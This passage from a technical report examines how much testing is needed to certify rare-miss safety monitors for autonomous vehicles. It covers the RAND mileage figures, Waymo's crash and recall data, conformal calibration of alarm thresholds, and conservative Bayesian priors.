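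| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli expected little from this exception, because the designer of a flight-control system can't choose to give it fewer inputs, and programs with fewer inputs usually take longer to process each one. Checking an answer can also take longer than producing it. A perception monitor fits the exception better than flight control does. It processes every frame, but it can miss a hazard only when one is present, which in the running example is once per 100 hours. Demands are also rare for the reactor protection software that Littlewood and Wright discussed, so it was realistic to offer a test of 5,000 simulated demands. Checking the monitor's answers is still difficult, because someone has to establish independently whether each recording contains a hazard.

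Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit with Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who starts with no belief about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer has an even chance of seeing another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer needs a billion failure-free hours of evidence. If the monitor in the running example has run for 3 million test hours without a miss, a fleet of a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, has only a 1% chance of getting through its first year without one.

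Prior belief helps only if it is already strong. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the prior counts as b extra hours of failure-free running, added to the t₀ hours observed in testing. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, an assessor must start with a prior worth 999,000 hours, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the total.

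### The RAND study

The mileage argument became widely known through *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, based on US accident rates in 2013. It assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph.

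| Miles needed to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

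The imaginary fleet covers about 22 million miles a year, so the three distances for deaths would take it 12.5, 400 and about 500 years. The first row uses the zero-miss formula, with miles in place of encounters. The distances in the other rows are much longer because they allow for failures. Estimating the death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths, because chance alone can move a count of that size by roughly 20% in either direction. At the distance in the third row, a fleet that is truly 20% safer has an 80% chance of showing that it is safer at all. At 5 billion miles, its chance would be only 50%. If the fleet were 5% safer, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

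Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling cars. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years.

### What fleets have driven since

Google's project became the robotaxi company Waymo. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through the end of March and a current pace of over 4 million miles a week. Its safety data page later listed 271.3 million miles through June. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet covers the running example's 90 million miles in about five months and must have passed RAND's 275 million in July. The 11 billion miles would take 53 years.

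Driving 275 million miles does not settle the question of deaths, because RAND's figure assumes there are none. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not list them separately. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the rate RAND gives for human drivers.

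The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, a 95% reduction. These figures imply about 3 crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With three crashes, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with a human rate of 21. The count could still rise, because Waymo classes a case as unknown if it can't get the police report in time.

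The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has also independently checked less serious crashes, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that in about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since the upper bound on Waymo's rate, given 64 crashes, is about 1.6 per million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% that Waymo reports over its longer record.

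IIHS could not repeat the calculation for other companies, because US rules require them to report crashes but not miles.

### Why crash totals say little about one monitor

Most miles contain no hazard encounter. Suppose all of Waymo's cars had carried the monitor from the running example over their 271.3 million miles. At 30 mph, that distance takes 9 million hours and would include about 90,000 encounters. If each lasted five seconds, the encounters would fill only 126 of those hours. A monitor at the permitted miss rate would have missed nine hazards, and about one of those misses would have caused harm.

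A monitor that missed ten times as many hazards as its target allows would have missed 90, and nine of those misses would have led to harm. Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes with a reported injury, a count that would typically vary by 13 or 14 in either direction by chance alone. Eight extra harmful misses would be indistinguishable from that variation, so the crash total could look excellent even with such a monitor.

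A dangerous error also often ends without a crash. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The cars would stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, then drive on before the arm went back in. The software had wrongly classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions, so the error does not appear in crash statistics.

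On January 12, 2026, after the repair, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, gives a preliminary account. The car stopped and asked a remote human agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered no, and the car drove on. This failure was different because, in the terms used here, the system raised its alarm but the response to it failed. Again there was no crash, but if there had been one, a crash count alone could not have shown whether the monitor missed the hazard or someone answered a correct alarm wrongly.

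Past miles are also weak evidence about conditions in which the fleet has rarely driven. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets. In November 2026 California ordered the company off the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that three cars drove into one such zone near Burlingame despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo pointed out that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

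To estimate a monitor's miss rate from fleet driving, a developer has to log every hazard encounter, including those in which no alarm sounded, and count the misses.

### Objections to the mileage argument

RAND's most discouraging figures are for deaths, but a developer can learn much sooner from more common events. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had statistically significant reductions of 94% in crashes that set off an airbag and 86% in crashes with injuries. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and Waymo had none. That result could easily be luck, since a fleet that had such crashes at the human rate would have had none 30% of the time.

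Results on minor crashes carry over to deaths only if the ratio between the two stays roughly the same. An automated car may avoid most of the minor crashes that human drivers have and still make a rare fatal error. The running example relies on a similar ratio, the harmful share s, to estimate the risk of harmful misses from harmless ones. Counting the more common event is still the better plan in both cases, but testers also need evidence for the ratio.

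RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is also based on a small improvement over human drivers. If a fleet caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, 578 million miles with at most two deaths would be enough to show that it was safer, and the fleet would have an 87% chance of passing that test. At its current pace, Waymo could reach that distance in about a year and a half from July 2026. But a developer can't know beforehand that the improvement is so large, and a monitor only slightly better than its target would still need much more testing.

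The human benchmark is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that many crashes go unreported. They argue that accounting for this uncertainty would require even more miles. Waymo replies that the size of the human sample hardly matters. In its example, once the human record exceeds 100 million miles, almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from the smaller fleet. Waymo's argument holds for random error, but more miles do not correct a biased benchmark.

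The benchmark can also change depending on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. RAND's rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts a two-car collision once, whereas a test fleet has to count every crash involving one of its cars. For 2022, Waymo gives national rates of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. With the second figure, the crash-free distance in RAND's table falls from 1.6 million miles to 0.9 million.

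The software also changes while the miles add up, which is a harder problem. Waymo pools all its releases because splitting the record would leave too few miles in each part. That is reasonable for measuring the company's overall effect on road safety, but Waymo uses a separate safety assessment to judge a new release. Earlier miles could not have revealed the school-bus fault, for example, because it appeared only with the release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. If proving a monitor's miss rate takes five months of fleet driving, the developer has to leave the monitor and the camera software it checks unchanged for that time.

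The argument seems to lead to a deadlock, because a company must prove its cars safe before deploying them but has to deploy them to get the proof. Kalra and Paddock propose starting with pilot studies and planning from the outset for rules that change as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows the benefit of expanding gradually. If a fleet with no failures so far increases its total hours by a tenth, the observer without prior beliefs gives it a 91% chance of getting through the new hours without a failure, compared with 50% if it doubles its total.

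By the time the total has grown a hundredfold, the chance that no failure has occurred is 1%, whether the company expanded in one step or fifty. Smaller steps give the company a chance to stop after the first failure, before the fleet grows further, but this depends on how quickly it reacts. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school-bus event on September 22, 2025, and the corrected software reached the last of the affected cars on November 17.

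## What a conformally calibrated alarm threshold guarantees

A zero-miss test takes about 3/ε hazard encounters to show that a finished monitor misses at most a fraction ε of hazards. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new case among recorded ones, can set the monitor's alarm threshold with only about 1/ε recorded hazards, but its guarantee is weaker. For the running example's limit of 10⁻⁴, the zero-miss test requires 29,956 hazards and conformal prediction requires 9,999.

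Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to warning systems for drivers and robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They show that 30 recorded dangers are enough to tune a system to a guaranteed miss rate of 5%. This guarantee applies to the average miss rate over many repetitions of the tuning, each with a new sample of dangers. Showing that a single fixed monitor misses at most 5% takes more data, since even if it caught all 30 dangers, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 9.5%.

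### Ranking a new case among recorded hazards

Suppose software predicts where the surrounding cars will be in a few seconds, and a monitor has to warn the driver if one of them is going to come too close. The predicted distance to the nearest car serves as a score, and a low score looks dangerous. The prediction may be wrong, so the algorithm takes its threshold from recorded cases with a known outcome:

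1. Collect M recorded hazards, in which another car really did come too close, and compute the score that the software would have given each one beforehand.
2. Compute the score of the new case and count the recorded hazards that scored lower, breaking ties at random. Call this count r.
3. Compute q = (r + 1) / (M + 1).
4. Raise an alarm if q is at most 1 − ε.

The monitor stays silent only if a new case looks safer than nearly all the recorded hazards. Safe recordings don't affect the threshold, so a team can collect hazards on purpose without invalidating the guarantee, as long as those hazards are typical of the ones that occur in later use.

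The proof assumes only that the recorded cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy this assumption, but full independence isn't required. For example, successive moments of one drive are closely related, yet each moment on its own can be exchangeable with recordings from other drives.

If the new case is in fact a hazard, it is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only in the safest-looking places, and there are at most ε(M + 1) + 1 of those. Dividing by M + 1 gives the bound that Luo and colleagues prove:

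probability of a miss ≤ ε + 1 / (M + 1)

The second term allows for rounding and is unnecessary when ε(M + 1) is a whole number. With 19 recorded hazards and ε = 0.05, the monitor stays silent only if the new case looks safer than all 19. That happens to one hazard in 20, so the probability of a miss is 5%, although the formula gives 10%. With 18 recorded hazards, even the most cautious threshold that doesn't sound the alarm every time would miss one hazard in 19, or about 5.3%, which is above the 5% target. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum number of recorded hazards as (1 − ε)/ε. Luo and colleagues, who use the looser formula, recommend about 30 for a 5% target.

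### The driving and grasping experiments

For the driving experiments, Luo and colleagues used an existing program, Trajectron++, to forecast the paths of other road users. They took one trajectory from each recorded scene, because trajectories from the same scene are related. The nuScenes dataset has 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft dataset has about 16,000. The calibration data included only 50 to 70 hazards from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the miss rate always stayed within the proved bound, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%.

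A single calibrated monitor's miss rate can be far from the average. Luo and colleagues also argue that misses do not cluster, because the miss rate varied little between the Lyft splits. But the variance they report at ε = 0.04 is 0.0019, a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the miss rate itself. This variation isn't evidence of clustering, because calibrating on 50 independent hazards would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the limited number of test cases adds to it.

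In the grasping experiment, a neural network predicted whether a robot gripper would manage to pick up a simulated object, and the monitor had to warn of failures. With ε at 5%, the monitor missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. With ε at 10%, it missed 10% and the false alarms fell to 4%. Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's predictions with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, because the guarantee doesn't depend on accurate predictions, but the monitor raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of the successful grasps, which made it useless.

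### What the 5% averages over

If 1,000 teams each recorded 19 hazards on the same roads and set the alarm threshold at the score of the safest-looking one, their monitors would miss 5% of hazards on average. But about 377 of the teams would have a monitor that misses more than 5%, including about 135 whose monitor misses more than 10% and about 50 whose monitor misses more than 14.6%.

To see where the 377 comes from, take the score c that exactly 5% of all hazards exceed. A team's monitor misses more than 5% of hazards only if its threshold is below c, which means none of the team's 19 recorded hazards scored above c. The probability of this is 0.95¹⁹, or about 37.7%.

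A team that wants 95% confidence that its own monitor misses at most 5% of hazards needs 59 hazards to calibrate the threshold, the same number that a zero-miss test for a 5% miss rate requires. The team can use the same 59 hazards to set the threshold and to certify it, provided it chose the scoring method beforehand and sets the threshold at the score of the safest-looking hazard.

Collecting more hazards doesn't help if the team uses them all to reduce false alarms. With 59 hazards, the team can choose a less sensitive threshold that misses two of them and still have the average guarantee of 5%, but there is a 43% chance that the monitor's miss rate will be above 5%. The excess shrinks as the calibration set grows. Lindemann and colleagues explain that the monitor's miss rate follows a beta distribution, which narrows with more data. With 999 hazards and a threshold that misses 49 of them,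 the distribution's standard deviation is only 0.7 percentage points.

### Does confidence take 1/ε² hazards?

Luo and colleagues say that a standard guarantee with stated confidence needs on the order of 1/ε² hazards, compared with 1/ε for theirs. They derive the 1/ε² figure from Hoeffding's inequality, which they call the tightest possible bound up to constants. To show that the miss rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 hazards without a miss, while the exact binomial bound requires 59.

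| Miss rate | Average guarantee | 95% confidence, exact bound | 95% confidence, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 29,956 | 150 million |

The claim is right for measuring a rate near 50% to within ε, but not for showing that misses are rare. With the exact bound, being confident in one particular monitor requires about three times as many hazards as a guarantee that holds only on average across monitors, however strict the target. Luo and colleagues' method still needs relatively few hazards, but most of its apparent advantage comes from comparing it with a loose inequality.

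Some versions of conformal prediction do give confidence in a single calibration set. The simplest one that Lindemann and colleagues describe corrects the threshold with the same Hoeffding inequality, so it too needs about 600 hazards for 5%. They mention another that uses the beta distribution directly and needs far fewer.

### One driver or a whole fleet

For a driver who will meet one hazard, the average guarantee is enough. The driver doesn't know whether the manufacturer's calibration set was lucky or unlucky, and the 5% already averages over both. Luo and colleagues argue similarly that most drivers will not have more than one collision, so they have little reason to care whether misses occur in clusters.

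They concede that a company with a large fleet may find the guarantee less reassuring, because related situations can make several warnings fail at once. Even if the hazards are independent, a fleet has a problem because every car uses the same threshold. Suppose a million cars each drive 300 hours a year and meet one hazard per 100 hours, for a total of 3 million hazards a year. If the manufacturer calibrates the monitor on 9,999 recorded hazards, the expected number of misses is at most 300 a year. But there is a 37% chance that this monitor's miss rate is above 10⁻⁴, and a 5% chance that it is above 3 × 10⁻⁴, which means about 900 or more misses a year. More driving does not average this out, because the threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

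If each car's threshold came from its own calibration set, cars that miss more hazards than expected would be balanced across the fleet by cars that miss fewer. In practice, all the cars share one threshold, so a manufacturer or regulator who approves it needs the larger number of hazards.

### Which errors the guarantee covers

A conformally calibrated monitor may have no bound on how often it misses a hazard. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates its threshold on successful robot runs, which limits how often the monitor flags a success as a failure. A monitor that never raised an alarm would meet that guarantee. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out a similar gap in object detection, where some methods guarantee the accuracy of the boxes around detected objects, but the guarantee doesn't cover objects the detector missed.

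It also matters what counts as one example, because a running monitor checks its score many times during one drive and the checks are closely related. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) adapted Luo and colleagues' algorithm to this situation. From each recorded run, they kept only the moment when the perception error first exceeded a set limit, so each run contributed at most one hazard. They tested the method on a simulated aircraft that taxied by camera and braked when the monitor raised an alarm. After calibration on 100 runs, the miss rate in 900 test runs stayed within the bound at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even with a 5% limit on misses.

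A monitor can also meet an overall guarantee while handling one group of hazards badly. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studied software that checks surgical video to confirm that the surgeon has reached a safe view before cutting. Calibration held the rate of wrong confirmations to about 10% overall, but the rate reached 17% to 21% in videos on which experts disagreed. A confidence guarantee for a single threshold hardly helped, because it still applied to the overall rate. Certifying the disputed videos separately reduced the errors, but one version of the software then gave a timely confirmation in only 11% of the cases where it should have, down from 33%.

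### Rates achieved in 2025 and 2026

Recent monitors mostly use miss-rate targets between 1% and 10%. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that warns test pilots a quarter of a second before the aircraft's sideways acceleration becomes unsafe. They calibrated it on 50 unsafe simulated flights, tested it on 500 trajectories, and repeated this with ten calibration sets. The average miss rate stayed below the target, but 50 unsafe flights are too few to support a target below about 2%.

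*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares a conformal threshold with one that balanced missed and false detections. The monitor had to recognise from images when a simulated car had reached a goal. The conformal threshold cut the share of missed detections from 17% to 7% but raised the share of detections that were wrong from 13% to 21%.

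The lowest rate comes from fire alarms. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, took two published detectors and 4,306 test images, set the threshold on one half of the images and measured the errors on the other, 200 times over. With a common fixed threshold, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other 8.4%. Calibration brought both to within about 0.2 percentage points of each target on average:

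| Target miss rate | Average miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% to 9.9% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| 5% | 4.8% to 4.9% | 1.2% to 3.0% |
| 1% | 0.9% to 1.0% | 6.7% to 21.9% |

The ranges cover both detectors and three ways of combining detections into one score. The miss rate on an individual split could exceed the target, as expected, because the guarantee holds only on average. At the 5% target, the detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire.

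In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the unusual step of seeking confidence in one threshold. Their monitor predicts failures of robots that a neural network controls using camera images and written instructions. They use exact binomial tests to find a threshold that, with 90% confidence, meets limits on both false alarms and late or missing alarms. If none qualifies, the procedure returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limits. When it did return one, both limits held on new episodes of familiar tasks. An ordinary conformal threshold for false alarms met its limit in only 57% to 71% of the runs.

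Podolinsky and colleagues had 92 to 120 recorded failures per run. Because they searched many thresholds from 40 starting points, each search had to use a 99.75% confidence level. At that level, they could not certify a miss rate below 4.9%, even if the monitor caught all 120 failures in time.

### The distance to 1 in 10,000

Sandireddy's best average, 0.9%, is 90 times the running example's limit, and a 5% target is 500 times. The first obstacle to meeting the limit is recording enough hazards. At one encounter per 100 hours, recording the 9,999 needed takes about a million hours of driving, or 30 million miles at 30 mph. Luo and colleagues prove that no method based on ranking alone can avoid this problem. With only 50 recorded hazards, a monitor with a guaranteed miss rate of 10⁻⁴ would have to raise an alarm in about 99.5% of safe cases.

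Even with enough hazards, the score must separate them from safe situations almost perfectly. The worst misses in Sandireddy's study were images in which the detector found nothing, so only a permanent alarm would have caught them. Some of these images had doubtful labels. For example, the dataset counts a plume from a power plant's cooling towers as smoke. With 9,999 recorded hazards and a target of 10⁻⁴, the safest-looking hazard sets the threshold, so a single harmless scene mislabelled as a hazard could make the monitor raise an alarm at almost everything.

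## Using evidence from before the test

The zero-miss test's figure of 29,956 encounters takes no account of earlier evidence about the monitor. By the time a team runs such a test, it has usually reviewed the design, analysed parts of the code, run simulations and perhaps observed an older version in use for years. A Bayesian assessor turns this evidence into a prior and then updates it with the test results.

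The prior assigns a probability to each possible miss rate m. After n encounters without a miss, the assessor multiplies each probability by (1 − m)ⁿ, the chance of that result if the miss rate is m, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This moves almost all of the probability on high miss rates to low ones. The confidence that m is at most a bound b is then the total probability of the miss rates at or below b.

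### Why an ordinary prior is hard to justify

This calculation needs a complete distribution, with a probability for every range of miss rates. Assessors often pick a standard curve for convenience. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object that such a curve adds assumptions the assessor has no evidence for, and that these assumptions can determine the result when a test contains few or no failures.

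Two common choices for an assessor who knows little are the uniform prior, which gives all rates between 0 and 1 equal weight, and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. To reach 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁴, the assessor needs 29,955 encounters without a miss under the uniform prior and about 19,200 under the Jeffreys prior. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a Jeffreys prior for favouring rates near zero, since someone with no knowledge should favour none. The uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it gives a miss rate below 10⁻⁴ a probability of only 1 in 10,000.

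Asking experts for the whole curve doesn't solve the problem. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), say that experts struggle to give even one or two points on it and are very poor at judging its extreme tails. They cite the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The original requirement allowed its main protection software to fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000. Industry experts could not agree that the development process, testing and code analysis supported that figure with enough confidence. After a review of the whole plant's safety case, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead.

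### The worst prior that fits one belief

The 2011 paper also introduced conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest confidence that any prior fitting that part would give. Zhao and colleagues' version for an upper bound works as follows:

1. Choose an engineering goal ε, a miss rate well below the required bound b.
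2. State the confidence θ, before the test, that m is at most ε.
3. Put all of θ exactly at ε. The assessor has said nothing about how far below the goal m might be, and a monitor exactly at ε is the one most likely to miss something in the test.
4. Put the remaining 1 − θ just above b. Of all the unacceptable monitors, these have the best chance of passing. Any weight between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there.
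5. Update this two-point prior with the test results.

After n encounters without a miss, the confidence that m is at most b is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The running example's bound is b = 10⁻⁴. If the goal is ten times stricter, ε = 10⁻⁵, and θ = 0.75, then after 20,509 encounters without a miss, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.815 and (1 − b)ⁿ is 0.129. The two terms are 0.75 × 0.815 = 0.611 and 0.25 × 0.129 = 0.032, so the confidence is 0.611 / 0.643, or 95%. With the prior, the test needs about 9,400 fewer encounters than the zero-miss test, a reduction of nearly a third.

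The saving depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence θ that m is at most 10⁻⁵ | Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 8,302 |
| 75% | 20,509 |
| 50% | 32,715 |
| 25% | 44,921 |
| 10% | 57,127 |

An assessor with θ below about 56% needs a longer test than one who uses no prior. An assessor with θ at 95% already has the required confidence and doesn't need a test, so any claim of a θ that high deserves close scrutiny.

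The length of the test depends as much on the goal as on the confidence in it. With θ still at 0.75 but a less strict goal of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the test takes 36,914 encounters, because a monitor at the goal misses about half as often as one just above the bound, which makes the two harder to tell apart. A goal of zero, meaning the monitor may never miss, still requires 18,458 encounters.

### Two meanings of 95%

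Suppose 1,000 monitor designs reach the test, 750 of them with a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ and 250 with a rate just above 10⁻⁴. Each faces 20,509 encounters. About 611 good designs and 32 bad ones pass, so 95% of the designs that pass meet the requirement. Bayesian confidence is this probability that the claim is true, given the prior and the result.

The figure of 29,956 is based on classical, or frequentist, confidence. A bad design has a 12.9% chance of passing here, so the same clean test supports the bound with only 87% classical confidence. If only 100 of the 1,000 designs were good, 81 good and 116 bad ones would pass, and the share of passing designs that meet the requirement would fall to 41%. Classical confidence would still be 87%, because it doesn't depend on how many of the original designs were good.

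A developer can't always choose between Bayesian and frequentist estimates. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists conservative Bayesian inference among the most common estimation methods in vehicle safety research, but notes that various standards require frequentist estimates.

### Self-driving cars and the RAND figures

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND study's question of how many miles without a death would show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. RAND's answer was 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues assumed a company that aims for a death rate 100 times lower than the human one. With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet this goal, they would have to drive only 69 million miles without a death. With 10% confidence, they would have to drive 476 million. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the prior reduces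 the miles required only if this confidence, θ, is above about one half.

No amount of driving without a death can give any confidence in a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in any rate below ε and the worst prior puts no weight there. Claims slightly weaker than the goal are possible, but they take far more miles than the classical calculation. If the assessor has evidence for a stricter goal, adding it to the prior removes the limit, but that evidence must come from outside the road test.

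Zhao and colleagues expect the strongest prior evidence to come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car without using machine learning. Engineers can verify such a subsystem with conventional methods, which they can't yet do for the neural networks that drive the car.

### What one miss does to the prior

Strong prior belief in a monitor helps its case when the test contains no misses, but can hurt it otherwise. After a miss, the worst prior places θ at the lowest miss rate the assessor considers possible, instead of at the goal. A miss is extremely unlikely at that rate, so observing one counts almost entirely against the hypothesis that the monitor is good.

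In the running example, with θ = 0.75 and a lowest possible miss rate of 10⁻⁶, a test with one miss takes about 65,200 encounters, compared with 47,437 in the classical calculation. If the lowest possible rate is 10⁻⁷, it takes about 87,600. If the assessor sets no lower limit, a single miss reduces the confidence to zero, and no further testing can restore it.

The same effect appears in the calculations for cars. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre or engine can fail however good the software is. After one death, showing a rate of at most 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with their method at θ = 0.9. After 43 deaths, showing the weaker claim of at most 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ takes 6.4 billion miles with the uniform prior and 78.9 billion with their method.

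In the most recent development of the method, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing, given any number of past successes and failures. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and states a probability for each.

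Salako and Muhammad used their result to re-examine Littlewood and Wright's stricter rule for reactor software, which required a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands and assumed a uniform prior. They kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates up to 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴.

| Failures so far | Total demands, full uniform prior | Total demands, three facts only |
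|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

Without failures, the total is ten times as high, even though the three facts agree with the uniform prior. Most of the confidence in the original rule therefore came from the shape of the curve inside the three intervals. The choice of intervals can even make the target unreachable. If the upper dividing line is above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of at 10⁻⁴, no number of successes after a single failure is enough. Salako and Muhammad treat repairs the same way Littlewood and Wright do.

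The worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst case for another. After the 20,509-encounter test in the running example, the prior that was worst for the bound gives an 87.8% probability that the monitor will miss nothing in the next 10,000 encounters. The lowest probability consistent with the same belief is 86.6%, which results from placing the uncertain 25% at a miss rate of about 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ instead of just above 10⁻⁴. An assessor who chose this method to be cautious would therefore get an optimistic answer by reusing the first prior for the second question.

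### Building confidence in stages

A company planning a small pilot needs to know that the pilot will probably go well, but not yet that its monitor would be safe enough for a million cars. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much confidence each period of safe operation gives that the next will also be safe.

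Their simplest case starts with a probability that the system has no dangerous faults at all, which they consider plausible only for very simple systems. If that probability is 90%, then after any period of operation without a mishap, the chance of completing a further period five times as long without one is at least 94%. An observer without prior beliefs would put that chance at only 1 in 6. The method needs a strong prior. To be 95% sure that the system will run without a mishap for as long as it already has, an assessor needs to start with 82% confidence that it is free of dangerous faults. An assessor who starts at 50% can be 95% sure only for a further period one-fifth as long as the past operation.

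With a fixed fleet, two months of safe driving would then cover the next ten. The covered period is shorter for a growing fleet, because more cars are on the road each month. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, one safe year covers roughly the next year and five months. Five safe years cover the next 7.2, but if the company doubles production at that point, the period falls to 5.8 years. The period lengthens again as the larger fleet accumulates safe driving.

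The promise is weaker for a monitor that may merely have a low miss rate. A monitor whose miss rate is exactly the goal of 10⁻⁵ has only a 37% chance of handling 100,000 encounters without a miss, however sure the assessor is that it meets the goal. Shorter periods are more realistic. A pilot fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 300 hours a year and meeting one hazard per 100 hours, would have 3,000 encounters a year. After the 20,509-encounter test with θ = 0.75, the worst-case probability that the fleet goes a year without a miss is 95.6%.

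In the simplest case, one mishap removes all the confidence. Bishop and colleagues think this is right early on, when a safe vehicle should have no serious accidents. Later, even an acceptably safe fleet will have some accidents of this kind, so the method no longer applies. The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, which they think is realistic for a heavy truck in a mine but not for today's frequently updated passenger cars.

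### Evidence from an older version

Strictly, updating the monitor resets its count of successful encounters to zero. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this rule too strict because a small change rarely ruins a system's reliability, so the old record is still somewhat relevant.

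To measure that relevance, the assessor states a second confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. The assessor might base this on the removal of known faults or the addition of an independent safety check. Neither guarantees improvement, since a bug fix can introduce another bug. Salako and colleagues suggest setting φ according to how often similar changes have made similar systems worse.

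Zhao and colleagues' formula for updates adds this belief to the earlier one. Suppose the old version has handled A encounters and the new one B, all without a miss. If the old version's miss rate could be as low as zero, the worst prior leaves three possibilities, with these weights:

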